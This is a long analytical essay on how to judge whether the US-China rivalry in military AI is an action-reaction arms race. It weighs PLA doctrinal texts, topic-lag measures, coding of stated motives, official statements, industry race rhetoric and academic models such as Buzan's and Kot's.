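| Doctrinal textbooks | Scholars at the PLA's National Defense University and Academy of Military Sciences | To teach officers how the PLA expects to fight | Which ideas the PLA has accepted |
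| PLA Daily, including its theory pages | Journalists, officers and military academics | To spread approved ideas and discuss how to apply them | What the PLA is willing to print |
| Military journals | Officers, instructors and defense engineers | To join debates and advance their careers | What specialists worry about and recommend |
| Research papers | Military and civilian scientists | To report results | Which methods and models they used |
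| Patents | Institutes and companies | To claim an invention | Which designs they considered |

PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. Nothing appears in it without authorization (Lim, 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). It is therefore good evidence of what the PLA endorses, but not of what officers privately believe. A signed article on the theory pages is weaker evidence of endorsement than an editorial, because it may be one officer's proposal that nobody has adopted.

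The most authoritative texts are rarely the most specific. A textbook is meant to be used for years, so it is unlikely to explain why a unit ordered a particular drone. A research paper may name the exact American system its authors want to jam, but it does not bind the PLA.

### How intelligentization entered doctrine

PLA Daily was discussing an "intelligentized" military revolution by January 2016. In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. But *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that the PLA had still released no official guidance on its concepts for such a war and that its definitions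 remained purposefully vague.

Xi's October 2017 speech makes later texts harder to interpret, because an officer who called for more AI after it may have been responding to the United States or repeating Xi. Earlier texts are better evidence of where the idea came from. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) surveyed them a month after the speech.

Kania found that PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset Strategy. They feared a "technological surprise attack" and a "generational gap" with American forces, like the one that had opened when the PLA fell behind in information technology. These fears are only indirect evidence for the claim in her Hoover Institution essay that American concepts intensified China's military modernization.

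But Kania also wrote that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016 had shaped the PLA's thinking about AI more than any war had. The match prompted high-level seminars, and one Chinese commentary compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The match came two months after PLA Daily's January article, so it did not introduce the idea of intelligentization, though it probably convinced many more officers. It was also closer to a common cause affecting both militaries than to an American military move, since the commentators were impressed by a machine that could plan.

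Foreign wars are another trigger. The PLA has long studied other countries' wars, and Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* examines Chinese analysts' views in light of recent conflicts in which AI changed the speed of fighting. A lesson from Ukraine suggests that China and the United States are responding to a common cause, but a lesson from the American war with Iran would concern what American forces can do, and could be evidence that China is reacting to the United States.

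The PLA's interest in AI may also come from doubts about its own officers. Kania thought AI could appeal to leaders who distrusted their subordinates and struggled to find skilled people. Senior commanders already tended to bypass the chain of command and direct small units themselves, and information technology had made this worse.

Lim develops this explanation using more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles related to AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. The number stating that a human commander has the final say over AI grew at a faster rate, from 45 to 153. Meanwhile, by late January 2026, Xi had removed five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his officers and his hope that machines will make up for them.

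If Lim is right, much of the PLA's interest in AI has domestic causes. But he inferred this motive, and an official newspaper would be unlikely to print it. The growth in AI coverage also came before the January 2026 removals, though earlier purges or longer-standing distrust could have contributed. Lim searched for terms about AI, command and party control, so his counts don't show how often the articles cited the United States as a reason for wanting AI.

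### Threat, model and tool

Chinese writers use American material for different purposes, so counting references to the United States would not measure reaction. They may treat an American program as a threat that the PLA has to answer, study it as a model to copy, or use an American product as a tool for building their own systems. Only the first is direct evidence of an action-reaction dynamic, and it is strong evidence only if the writer connects a particular American move to a change in Chinese plans.

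Bresnick's study shows how much military writing about AI falls short of this. He searched a Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with words such as "weapon" and "deterrence". He read 130 relevant articles and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA personnel wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest had other authors or gave no affiliation.

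Most of the experts Bresnick analyzed thought the United States was ahead in military AI. This is partly because of how they were selected, since people writing about obstacles are likely to think their own side is behind. But criticizing the PLA can damage a career, so other authors may have kept similar doubts to themselves. Bresnick notes that American experts increasingly worry that China is ahead. If each side thinks it is behind, both have a motive to speed up, but the articles don't show that either did.

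Many of the obstacles had little to do with the United States. China had not fought a war in more than four decades, so the authors worried that it had too little combat data to train AI. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Both problems give China reason to collect and digitize data regardless of what the Pentagon does.

Chinese military writers often use the United States as a benchmark. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. They describe matching or exceeding American capabilities by mid-century as the PLA's most ambitious goal. That goal shows awareness of the United States, but the same official media also wrote often about using AI for logistics, which any large military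 would want.

American programs also serve as models. Kania reported that several PLA articles analyzed Deep Green, a project by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to predict how a battle might develop and suggest options to the commander. Deep Green dated from the mid-2000s, so by 2017 it was more useful as a design to learn from than as a warning of what the PLA would soon face. Some of the writers Bresnick studied instead treated the United States as a cautionary example. They claimed that the American military had delayed buying more unmanned systems because its existing ones did not work together well, and they wanted the PLA to set common standards.

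In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Noon finds it unclear whether the PLA is close to a military revolution or is merely following post-Cold War American approaches. Copying those approaches would not by itself show that the PLA felt threatened.

Within about a month, one PLA institute looked to the US both for an example of military AI and for a tool to build its own. According to Haver, a researcher at the War Research Institute of the Academy of Military Sciences published an article in May 2024 on how the US military was exploring generative AI. The article described a Pentagon program, begun a year earlier, for gathering and analyzing public information. In June, the institute filed a patent application for using a language model to turn online news of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis. The application discussed using OpenAI's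 GPT-3.5 Turbo to adapt the model for this task.

Patent applications may list models that the inventors never used. Another institute of the academy named ChatGPT, Claude and Llama in one application, along with several Chinese models. The National University of Defense Technology put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the invention used OpenAI's software.

In July 2026, Baptista reported for Reuters that the Chinese military had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, another example of China using America as a tool. The evidence came from over 80 Chinese papers and patents. The technique, called distillation, trains a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model can then run locally without vast computing power, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).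 The Jamestown Foundation compiled some of the material, and a collection assembled this way can't show what share of PLA research relies on American models.

A Chinese military system can rely on an American model without being a reaction to the US government's actions. Distilling a large model into a smaller one could be partly a response to American chip controls, since the smaller model needs less computing power. But drones and closed military networks need small models even when chips are plentiful.

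Researchers at a Chinese police university also warned that ChatGPT, an American tool, might bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. That concern gives the security services a reason to prefer a Chinese model, so it could affect what they buy even without an American military program to respond to.

### Measuring a lag in subject matter

If Chinese researchers copy American ones, their choice of topics should follow American choices after a delay. Three researchers at RAND measured such a delay across AI research in general. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, searched a database of publications for 64 AI terms and counted each country's papers by year, up to 2018. They defined the lag like this:

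lag for a topic in year y = the smallest whole number d for which China's papers in year y + d ≥ American papers in year y

In 1987, for example, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks. Chinese institutions first passed that number in 1993, when they published 220, so the lag for 1987 was six years. The average lag across all the terms shrank by about 0.6 years each year and disappeared around 2011.

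This lag mixes subject matter with size, because a country with few researchers will be behind on nearly every topic. So Ish and colleagues also compared the share of papers that each country devoted to each topic:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all topics, of the absolute difference between the two shares

A distance of 0 means the two mixes of topics are identical, and 1 means they share no topics. The invented example below compares Chinese military papers from 2020 with American ones from two different years.

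| Topic | China, 2020 | United States, 2020 | United States, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Decision support | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Logistics | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Distance from China, 2020 | | 0.20 | 0.05 |

China's 2020 mix is much closer to the American mix of 2017 than to the 2020 one, which suggests a lag of about three years.

In the data, China's mix of AI research topics in the 2000s looked more like America's in the 1990s than America's in the same decade. The two countries' mixes became much more alike after 2010. One reason for the earlier gap was that American researchers lost interest in neural networks faster than Chinese researchers did. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, so a lag in topics does not mean that Chinese research was worse.

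Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, measured overlap by dividing the number of keywords that US and Chinese papers shared by the total number of keywords in either. On this measure, China's lag behind the US disappeared in 2018, and they interpreted the pattern as rapid imitation followed by independence. But a lag would also appear if both countries were following the same technical advances and China was slower to adopt them.

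Ish and colleagues found no clear sign in the data of when the two countries became rivals. The number of Chinese papers grew by about 34 percent a year until it caught up with the American number in 2008–09, then by only about 8 percent. The slowdown could look like China reacting to having caught up, but they suggest that something else, such as the number of journals accepting AI papers, may have limited growth in both countries.

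Neither study can settle what the PLA was doing, because both covered AI research as a whole. The RAND data also excluded papers in Chinese. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 papers from China in the English-language data, while the equivalent search of a Chinese database found 10,733.

Analysts could apply the same measures to military journals, using Chinese civilian research as a comparison. If PLA papers followed Chinese civilian laboratories more closely than they followed the American military, their ideas would more likely come from domestic science. Analysts should also pair papers on each topic with papers on countering it, such as American papers on drone swarms with Chinese papers on jamming them.

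### Coding stated motives

Topic counts don't reveal motives, so someone has to read the texts. A coding scheme, meaning a fixed set of rules for classifying passages, would make the results easier to check. For each passage that gives a reason for acquiring or developing AI, a coder would record:

- the date, the type of text and the author's institution;
- whether America appears as a threat, a model, a tool, a yardstick or not at all;
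- any other motive, such as a technical advance, a foreign war or a weakness in the PLA;
- whether the author names a particular American move, and whether it changed an existing plan.

Here is how the scheme would classify six passages from an invented article by a naval instructor.

| Invented passage | Code | Support for reaction |
|---|---|---|
| "The US Navy has tested a swarm of 200 drones, so we have moved our trial of swarm defenses from 2029 to 2027." | Threat, named move, changed plan | Strong |
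| "America's way of testing drones with start-ups is worth adopting." | Model | Weak |
| "We trained our recognition software on an American model's answers." | Tool | None |
| "The US military is still ahead of us in autonomy." | Yardstick | Weak |
| "Ukraine has shown what cheap drones can do to warships." | Foreign war | None |
| "Our junior officers take too long to make decisions." | Weakness in the PLA | None |

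Four of the six passages mention America, but only one strongly supports reaction. A keyword search would count all four.

Two people should code the same passages independently, but a high overall rate of agreement isn't enough to show that their coding is reliable. Suppose each labels 10 of 100 passages as threats, but only five of their choices are the same. They agree on 90 passages, including 85 that neither labeled a threat. Of the 15 that at least one of them labeled a threat, they agree on only a third.

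The sample should include articles that never mention the United States, or the result will exaggerate American influence. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which suited his purpose but disproportionately return articles about a rival. Researchers could apply the same rules to American military journals, where articles may also present a Chinese program as a threat, a model or a yardstick.

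### What if authors cite America to get funding?

A Chinese officer who already wants a new system has good reason to mention that the Americans are building one. Kania expected that the PLA's services might use intelligentization as an argument when competing for resources. Bresnick cites the vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, who warned that competition with the United States would make it "impossible" for Chinese companies to obtain the best foreign technology. He concluded that the government should fund companies developing materials for advanced sensors. The alliance's members stood to benefit from that funding, though he may well have been right.

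An author's earlier work can help show whether the American threat changed what the author wanted. Suppose an institute asked for underwater sensors in 2019 to map the seabed, then asked for the same sensors in 2024 to find American drones. The drones would probably be a new justification for an old plan. A 2024 request for a different sensor, tuned to the noise those drones make, would be much stronger evidence of a reaction.

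But the objection doesn't rule out reaction, since authors cite America because they expect that to persuade someone. If a general approves money for the sensors only because he fears the drones, his decision is a reaction even if the engineer who wrote the proposal never cared about them. The articles seldom show why the general approved the money.

Procurement notices could help connect the articles to decisions. The National University of Defense Technology, the most common affiliation among the authors Bresnick studied, also publishes requests for software. Researchers could check whether its articles about particular American systems preceded requests for countermeasures to those systems, and whether it had asked for similar equipment before the systems existed.

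## What can official statements prove?

Governments explain their military AI programs to the public and to each other. These statements are easy to find but also easy to make, especially for American officials asking Congress for money. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described the incentive in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

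Suppose American officials cite China for 90 percent of the programs that are reactions to it and 70 percent of those that aren't. An analyst who gives a program a 50 percent chance of being a reaction should raise that to only 56 percent if officials cite China for it, and lower it to 25 percent if they don't.

Chinese officials have different incentives. They readily blame American policy in general, which supports their claim that China's policy is defensive. But describing a particular PLA program as a response to an American one would reveal military plans and fit badly with Beijing's position that it does not seek an AI arms race.

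### What Chinese officials say about American military AI

China's State Council Information Office aimed its 2019 defense white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, at foreigners. The preface gives the paper's purpose as "helping the international community better understand China's national defense". In the paper, the office accused the United States of raising its military spending and pursuing "absolute military superiority". It also wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

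But they did not present the second development as a result of the first. They attributed the spread of military AI to a "new round of technological and industrial revolution", which is a common cause. They did warn of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap", but named no country. Kania had found the same fears in PLA writings about the Third Offset Strategy, so the drafters probably had the United States in mind.

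China's defense white paper states that THAAD, an American missile defense system in South Korea, had "severely undermined" the regional balance. Its survey of threats does not mention the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center or published AI strategy, although both predate the white paper. This is mild evidence that American AI programs were not one of Beijing's main public complaints. It is weaker evidence about what worried the PLA in private. CNAS (2019) noted that Chinese military writings for domestic readers often describe the United States as a powerful adversary. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation thought Beijing was trying to sway international opinion by presenting its quarrel with Washington as one between the United States and the world.

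The white paper is also hard to tie to any new decision. It called for faster development of an "intelligent military", but Xi had said much the same to the party congress in October 2017. An analysis in War on the Rocks found "no fundamental change" in the paper's account of Chinese strategy.

Spokespeople's answers can look more like reactions, because reporters ask them about particular American moves. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defense about the Pentagon's reported demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI and its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. In the ministry's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, the spokesman Jiang Bin warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could make *The Terminator* come true. He announced no Chinese program, budget or change of plan. His answer shows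 only that he was aware of American moves that were already in the news.

The ministry's English and Chinese texts also differ. According to the English version, China believes that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". In the Chinese version, Jiang calls for human primacy in military AI, but there is no clause about weapon systems. Xinhua's English-language report *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put that clause in its first sentence. A translator may have added a stock phrase, but an analyst who read only the English would credit Beijing with a more specific commitment than Jiang made in Chinese.

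Earlier that month, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about Pentagon talks with AI companies on tools for finding weak points in China's power grids and networks. The reporter quoted an unnamed person familiar with the Pentagon's stance, who called this "a response to what's coming out of China". Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, replied that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure "even before the development of AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

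Each side therefore blamed the other. Mao's argument is relevant to the counterfactual, since a country already probing its rival's networks would probably want better tools whatever the rival did. But she offered no evidence, and the American source was anonymous. Her promise to protect China's cyber security "with all measures necessary" does not commit Beijing to any action that an analyst could date or count.

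Other answers are even vaguer. When a reporter asked Jiang about the Pentagon's new National Defense Strategy in January 2026, he recommended "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation", according to SeaWaves (2026). He could have given the same answer about almost any American strategy.

Xi's remarks to the Politburo in July 2026 matter more, because he commands the PLA. Xinhua's official account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), says he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". It mentions neither the United States nor any American program. Xi tied the work to the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027, which the party had set years earlier. Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with corruption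 and mentioned the intelligent military system only after discussing party control.

The date also has a domestic explanation. Xi spoke on July 30, two days before the PLA's anniversary. The Politburo had also held study sessions on military subjects on July 24, 2023, and July 31, 2024, according to CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasized Comprehensively Strengthening Military Governance* (2023) and its notes on the 2024 session. The timing of Xi's speech therefore probably reflects the anniversary rather than an American announcement from the same month.

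Sun Zheng's lecture at the July 2026 session would be a better source. Sun, of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, made suggestions to decision-makers. If he argued for a change of plan because of an American program, the text would be good evidence of a reaction, but Xinhua reported only the lecture's subject.

### How American officials use China

American officials mention China far more often, though they seldom name a Chinese military AI program. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which describes a rivalry but doesn't identify a particular Chinese action.

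At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) subcommittee hearing in May, a senator spoke of China "rapidly closing the gap in artificial intelligence". The same senator also said that in Ukraine the time from innovation to battlefield use had shrunk "from months to minutes". If Congress had voted more money for AI the next day, those remarks would have supported two explanations: that the US was reacting to China, and that a common cause, such as the lessons of the war in Ukraine, was driving both countries.

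Politicians in both US parties talk about winning against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from that year, including President Biden's farewell address and a Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell each used this language. But the shared language has not produced agreement on policy. Biden's officials restricted chip exports to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued for selling chips so that Chinese AI would run on American hardware, and he also called this winning. A reason given for both a policy and its opposite does little to explain why a government chose either one.

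Private remarks should be more reliable than public ones, because the speaker has fewer people to persuade. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that senior Biden officials were "unusually blunt in private" and that every background conversation with them came back to China. But a background conversation with a reporter is not very private, and these officials were about to leave office with a record to defend. Their remarks are decent evidence that they were thinking about China, but don't identify a decision that would have gone differently without that concern.

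### Who benefits from calling it a race?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, has compiled a timeline of American talk of an AI "arms race". The institute argues that companies use the claim to fend off regulation and win public money. Its version of this argument in the record of an April 2025 House hearing (AI Now Institute, 2025) covers antitrust, data privacy and government funding for AI, and describes race-based arguments against antitrust as "cynically promoted by industry interests". The institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) makes a similar case about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks.

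Transformer, a publication about AI politics, has since told much the same story with newer examples. The table is drawn from its account.

| Date | Speaker | What the speaker said about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Its companies would overtake restricted American ones | Room to develop facial recognition |
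| 2019 | Mark Esper, Secretary of Defense | Its AI ambitions were a danger | Help from technology companies |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Its progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI |
| 2024 | Campaign against a California AI safety bill | The bill would let it "take the lead on AI" | No mandatory safety testing |
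| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | America "Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan to win the race |

Nearly everyone in the table stood to gain from being believed. One US intelligence official who looked back on Altman's claim concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

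It is harder to show that politicians got the idea from the companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. However, senators ask most of their questions after the witnesses have spoken, so the transcripts would show the same order even if the senators had held that view for years.

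People who consider the threat real reply that a speaker who stands to gain can still be right. Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Knowing who funds a writer also doesn't always reveal the writer's position. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also funded CSET and RAND, two institutions that Transformer criticizes for shaping Biden's China policy.

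Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on China that China was a "fast-following adversary" that hoped to overtake the United States by 2030, but that its ambitions "outstrip its abilities". The second claim makes him a little more believable than someone who warns that China is about to win, although it also supported his argument that Chinese companies have to steal.

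The best reply relies on tests of Chinese products. In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee pointed to a new open-weight model from Zhipu. An American AI developer had reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

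AI Now's argument is a good reason not to treat a company's warning as evidence of what China is doing. But American decisions may still have been reactions to China, since a senator who votes for drones because a lobbyist exaggerated the Chinese threat is reacting to what he believes China is doing.

A statement can also provoke the other side. Sacks of New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the US AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if talk of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. The Shanghai remark gives this some support, but it is a single anecdote about safety policy, and the plan may not have led the PLA to change anything.

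### From a PLA notice to an American bill

One possible channel of reaction is public. The PLA publishes a procurement notice, an American researcher finds it, and a member of Congress cites it to argue for restricting China or adopting AI faster. Most of these steps have dates, and the citation proves that the member knew about the notice, but not that the notice changed a decision.

In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce about Nvidia and DeepSeek. His letter cited the Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 findings from PLA procurement records (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He asked for safeguards to stop the PLA from benefiting from Nvidia's H200 chips and for tighter controls on Chinese AI models, according to Lokmat Times' *US lawmaker flags Nvidia tech use by China's PLA*. Trump had already moved to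 allow H200 sales to China (Channels Television, 2026). Moolenaar's committee had published a report attacking DeepSeek in April 2025, six months before Jamestown's findings, so he was already campaigning against the company when he used the procurement records as a new argument.

The House Select Committee on China has also claimed influence for its April 2025 report, saying in a later press release that a ban on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip "closely followed" it. But Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it of the new license requirement on April 9, a week before the committee published the report on April 16. The report could have contributed only if officials had seen its findings beforehand.

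Researchers sometimes time their work to a debate. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick opened their article for the Emerging Technology Observatory by noting that the House Foreign Affairs Committee would meet that Wednesday to discuss a package of bills on chips and other AI technology. Their evidence from PLA notices came after the bills were written, but it could still have changed votes or amendments.

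The most concrete restriction came in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. Moolenaar welcomed the order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). He gave spying, theft and the evasion of export controls as reasons, but did not mention the PLA's purchases.

The November 2026 report cited PLA notices that named Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek. According to IANS, its chairmen recommended extending federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek and keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. The notices could support a broader ban, but so could American companies' use of Qwen, and none of the report's five headline findings is about PLA purchasing. The investigation began in April, before the PLA published the May and July notices (assuming those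 are from 2026), so those notices can't have prompted it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that the chairmen also drew on classified briefings, which makes the notices' contribution even harder to isolate.

These restrictions may affect what the PLA can buy, but they are not military moves. Proposals for faster American adoption are more relevant to an action-reaction dynamic in military AI. Hvylya reports that CSET's researchers contrasted the PLA's quick experiments with American defense acquisition, which had long "moved at a glacial pace". Congress is sympathetic to the complaint. Its defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. But Congress passed that act in December 2025, before CSET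 published its study of PLA requests, so a test of the study's influence would have to use later legislation.

The best evidence that findings influenced a bill would be two drafts of it, one from before the findings and one from after. Suppose a bill barred chip sales only to companies on a military blacklist, CSET then reported that PLA units were buying through small suppliers that weren't on the list, and the sponsor added a clause about those suppliers. The new clause would be hard to explain without the findings, especially if the sponsor's staff had met the researchers between drafts. It would be weaker but useful evidence if a committee member who had opposed the bill then voted for it, citing a particular notice. If a lawmaker adds a footnote about the PLA to a letter that makes the same demands as before, the findings probably had no effect beyond the letter.

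### When a statement is strong evidence

A statement is stronger evidence if the speaker would have been unlikely to make it unless it were true. One reason may be that the statement could put the speaker's program at risk. An official who tells Congress that a program exists only to counter one Chinese aircraft gives Congress a reason to cancel it if China abandons the aircraft. Saying that the program helps with "the China fight" doesn't create that risk.

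Specific statements are also easier to check. Beijing named a system and a country in its complaint about THAAD, so an analyst can look for Chinese orders for equipment suited to defeating that system. An analyst can't do this with a complaint about "absolute military superiority", which doesn't identify a system.

A speaker can fit an explanation to a purchase after the fact, so a statement made beforehand is usually better evidence. Suppose Beijing announced that it would double its jammer orders if the United States based a drone swarm in Japan. The United States then did so, and the orders doubled. The announcement would be much stronger evidence that the deployment caused the increase than the same explanation offered a year after the purchase, provided that the PLA hadn't already planned the larger order and used the threat to get some credit for it.

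Statements against the speaker's interest are often the most persuasive. Hicks had told the public that Replicator was about China, so her later account of an adviser's "Trojan Horse" for procurement reform is believable partly because it complicates her earlier explanation. The 2019 white paper's admission that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries" probably did Beijing little harm, because it could reassure foreigners and justify more spending at home.

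*China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) comes closer to an admission. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, wrote that each country often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and devotes "equivalent or greater resources to catching up". He acknowledged that China denies seeking an AI arms race, but thought neither side was willing to appear weak. His account is more credible than a spokesman's denial because it is awkward for Beijing's official position. However, Qi is a scholar, not a military planner, and he gave no dated example of a program that either country started or changed for this reason.

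It would be even stronger evidence if a Chinese defense spokesman said that the PLA had accelerated a named program because of an American one. By contrast, it would be surprising for a Pentagon official to say that a new drone program had nothing to do with China.

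## What have studies of the whole rivalry concluded?

A few researchers have combined strategies, budgets, technical writings and official statements to explain the US–China rivalry in military AI as a whole. Most find that each side watches the other closely but also has its own reasons to want AI. They disagree about which matters more, and their methods usually can't settle the question.

Using more sources doesn't by itself make a causal claim stronger. Reuters' review of China's military use of DeepSeek drew on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, which together give a fuller picture than tenders alone. But none of them shows what China would have done if the Pentagon had done less.

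### Three models of one rivalry

In *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, Shkurti Özdemir (2024) asked whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race and what drives their rivalry. The book, from the Turkish think tank SETA, applies three models that Barry Buzan developed during the Cold War. One is the action-reaction model, with Buzan and Herring's variables of magnitude, timing and awareness. The last column of the table suggests what could have counted against each model.

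| Model | Main cause | Evidence the book assigns to it | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reaction | Threats from the rival | The form, size and timing of responses, awareness and motives | Programs that began before either side knew of or expected the other's |
| Domestic structure | Institutions and politics at home | Military research and production, private companies, acquisition procedures, political leaders | Plans that changed when the rival moved, while nothing changed at home |
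| Technological imperative | The advance of technology itself | Progress in AI, which moves between civilian and military use | Countries with the same technology that showed no military interest in it |

Shkurti Özdemir concludes that threats from abroad and motives at home both drive the rivalry, but that the technological imperative is the main force. She follows Buzan in treating the models as complementary. This is realistic, since a program can have several causes, but it makes each model hard to refute, because evidence that doesn't fit one can be explained by another.

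In her spending figures, for example, China's military spending rose by 110 percent between 2008 and 2022, while American spending fell by 14 percent. Someone testing for reaction in budgets would count the American fall as evidence against it. Shkurti Özdemir instead cites China's growth as a reason for the Obama administration's "rebalance" towards Asia, which would be a reaction in another form. She may be right, but budget figures can't be used to test the model if both a rise and a fall are taken to fit it.

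The evidence about private companies also fits more than one model. She counts it as evidence for domestic structure, but the Pentagon might hire a company because the PLA has hired a similar one, or because the company has just built something useful. To choose between the models, we would need to know why the Pentagon hired the company.

The conclusion that technology is the main driver is weaker than it sounds. Shkurti Özdemir describes the technological imperative as a permanent condition, so it can't explain the timing of any particular program. She also treats it more as a framework around the other two models than as a separate model, and it is unclear how a framework could be a bigger cause than the factors within it. The best support for the conclusion would come from countries that have the technology but no comparable rival. She reports that more than 60 countries have announced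 national AI strategies, which suggests governments can become interested in AI without a rival. But a national strategy need not involve weapons, and her detailed comparison covers only the United States and China.

She also classifies the rivalry as an "arms competition" rather than an arms race, because neither country wants a war soon. In Buzan's scheme, states in an arms competition already respond to each other's changes, though less intensely than in an arms race, so applying the label means assuming some reaction.

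Karaca's (2026) master's thesis, *The Military AI Competition Between the United States and China*, also rejects the term "arms race", but for a different reason. It sets four conditions for an arms race: a dispute over the balance of power, a military relationship between the two states, a new technology suited to weapons, and a sudden and lasting rise in both defense budgets. Karaca finds the first three but not the fourth, much as Scharre argued that AI spending was too small. This finding leaves open whether one side's moves cause the other's.

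### Kot on telling soldiers from civilians

In the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) accepts "arms race" as an imperfect metaphor and offers a more specific cause. Kot focuses on distinguishability, or how easily one state can tell whether another is using a technology for civilian or military purposes. Washington can allow a chip sale to a Chinese buyer if it is confident that the buyer only makes phones, but if the buyer might pass the chips to the PLA, the safe course is to treat every sale as a military one.

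Earlier writers mostly thought this depended on the technology. Kot argues that it also depends on the country, particularly on how far the state controls private companies and how closely civilian and military industry work together. He predicts that US export controls will tighten as Americans see more of either in China.

Kot's evidence is a single case, American policy towards China since 1949. He relies on histories of the Chinese economy and of US trade policy, American studies of military-civil fusion, and the Entity List, a US register of foreign organizations that face restrictions on receiving American technology. He divides the history into three periods, under Mao, Xi and the leaders between them, and finds that controls tightened and loosened as he predicted. The table uses the dates in his account to divide the history into shorter periods.

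| Period | Civilian and military users in China | US export controls | Washington's main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1971 | Impossible to separate in a state-run economy | Total embargo | Hostility after China entered the Korean War |
| 1971–1978 | Still impossible to separate | Non-strategic exports allowed | A common Soviet enemy |
| 1980s | Easier to separate | Looser controls and some arms sales | A common Soviet enemy |
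| 1990s and 2000s | Easier to separate | Sales to civilians, restrictions on the PLA | Trade, under an arms embargo imposed after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre |
| Under Xi | Harder to separate | Many more listed companies, then country-wide chip controls in 2022 | Fear that civilian technology will reach the PLA |

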